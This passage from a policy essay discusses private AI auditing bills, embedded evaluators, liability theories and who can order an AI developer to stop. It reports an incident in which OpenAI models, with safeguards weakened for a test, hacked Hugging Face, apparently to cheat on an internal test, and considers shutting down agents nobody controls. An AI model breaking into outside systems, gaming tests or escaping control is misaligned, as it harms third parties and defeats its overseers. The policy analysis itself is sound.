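Legislators in California and Illinois have also taken up private checking. California's SB 813 resembles Ball's plan. As State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and certified developers would get some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Under California's AB 1405, auditors would enrol in a public register, and people could report their misconduct to the state. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to undergo outside audits.

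A register could expose a dishonest auditor, and a legal duty prevents a developer from refusing an audit. But if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor still has the same conflict of interest as under Gujarat's old system. Who chooses the auditor may matter more than how often audits take place.

Rubenstein argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that states have a moral duty to protect people if Congress doesn't act. Private certifiers could make this easier, since one certifier could work in several states and a developer wouldn't have to deal with a separate inspector in each.

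Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. An embedded evaluator can study a model during training, whereas an ordinary auditor may see it only when the company is ready to release it. Embedding evaluators addresses the problem that outsiders know too little to judge a firm's claims.

By December 2026 the companies had only partly carried out these promises. Anthropic had hired Accenture as an evaluator. OpenAI had allowed the pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, but that was much less than a permanent presence. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company can end the arrangement when the findings become inconvenient.

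### What do legal scholars disagree about?

In November 2026, scholars at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum discussed what the attack on Hugging Face reveals about how government should respond, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026). One dispute in the wider debate is whether the courts can make developers pay for such harm.

Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not take legal action for the time being, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* Yet a lawsuit against OpenAI would have faced few of the usual practical obstacles, because OpenAI had admitted that its models were responsible, had described how it weakened their safeguards for the test, and could afford to pay damages.

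The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the law was the main obstacle to holding OpenAI liable. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had trained the employee. When a model does it, the victim has to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent, which is difficult when nobody agrees on what reasonable care means and the developer holds the evidence. Weil wants rules like those for keepers of wild animals, who must pay for the harm their animals do even if the keepers were careful.

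Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of negligence instead. Courts can adapt a negligence rule to new cases, but Ball objects that judges and juries without technical knowledge would then set the first standards for AI. Ball and Weil disagree less about the attack itself. More than a year before it, Ball wrote that a developer should probably be liable if a model escaped during testing and harmed strangers. His safe harbour concerns misuse by customers.

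Three Harvard scholars suggest sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that they borrow from medieval English law, which held owners responsible for dangerous dogs but treated wolves as something to eliminate. The comparison shows that liability, insurance and certification all need an owner, so they can't work for a system that has none.

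Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warns that self-serving hype about the attack could lead regulators to choose the wrong fixes. Some advocates of private checking also have a stake in it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, and Freedman runs Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his plan. Their arguments may still be right, but a legislature should ask for evidence like that from Gujarat before relying on them.

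### Who can order a stop?

A private inspector may find a danger that requires a firm to stop at once. Clark and Hadfield would let private regulators revoke a firm's permission to operate, but a regulator that did so would lose a paying customer. The certifiers Ball proposes could withdraw a developer's legal protection, which would make continuing riskier but not illegal. If insurance were compulsory, an insurer could make continuing illegal by cancelling the firm's policy, but it couldn't enforce that law. An embedded evaluator could only warn others about the danger.

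Hadfield and Freedman conclude that only a government can set minimum standards for everyone, decide who is liable, and license the organisations that do the checking. A forced stop also needs the authority of a public official or a court. This brings back the danger that whoever holds that authority will use it too late or against a political enemy.

The firm can usually act fastest, but it will wait for stronger evidence than society should require. Suppose a two-week stop costs the firm $770 million, as in the earlier example, and would prevent a catastrophe if one were about to happen. If the catastrophe would do $50 trillion of harm, the stop is worthwhile for society when the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 65,000. But the firm can lose at most $1 trillion, so it would stop only if the chance were above about 1 in 1,300. An official might be more or less cautious, depending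 on whether she expected more blame for a mistaken stop or for a missed danger.

Legal authority may still not be enough to shut down an AI agent that nobody controls. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, one of the three scholars behind the comparison with dogs, explains that someone would have to trace the harm to the agent, find the hardware it was running on and the person responsible, and have a way to force that hardware off. If the agent were running in a foreign data centre, an American court or official might have no practical power to do so.
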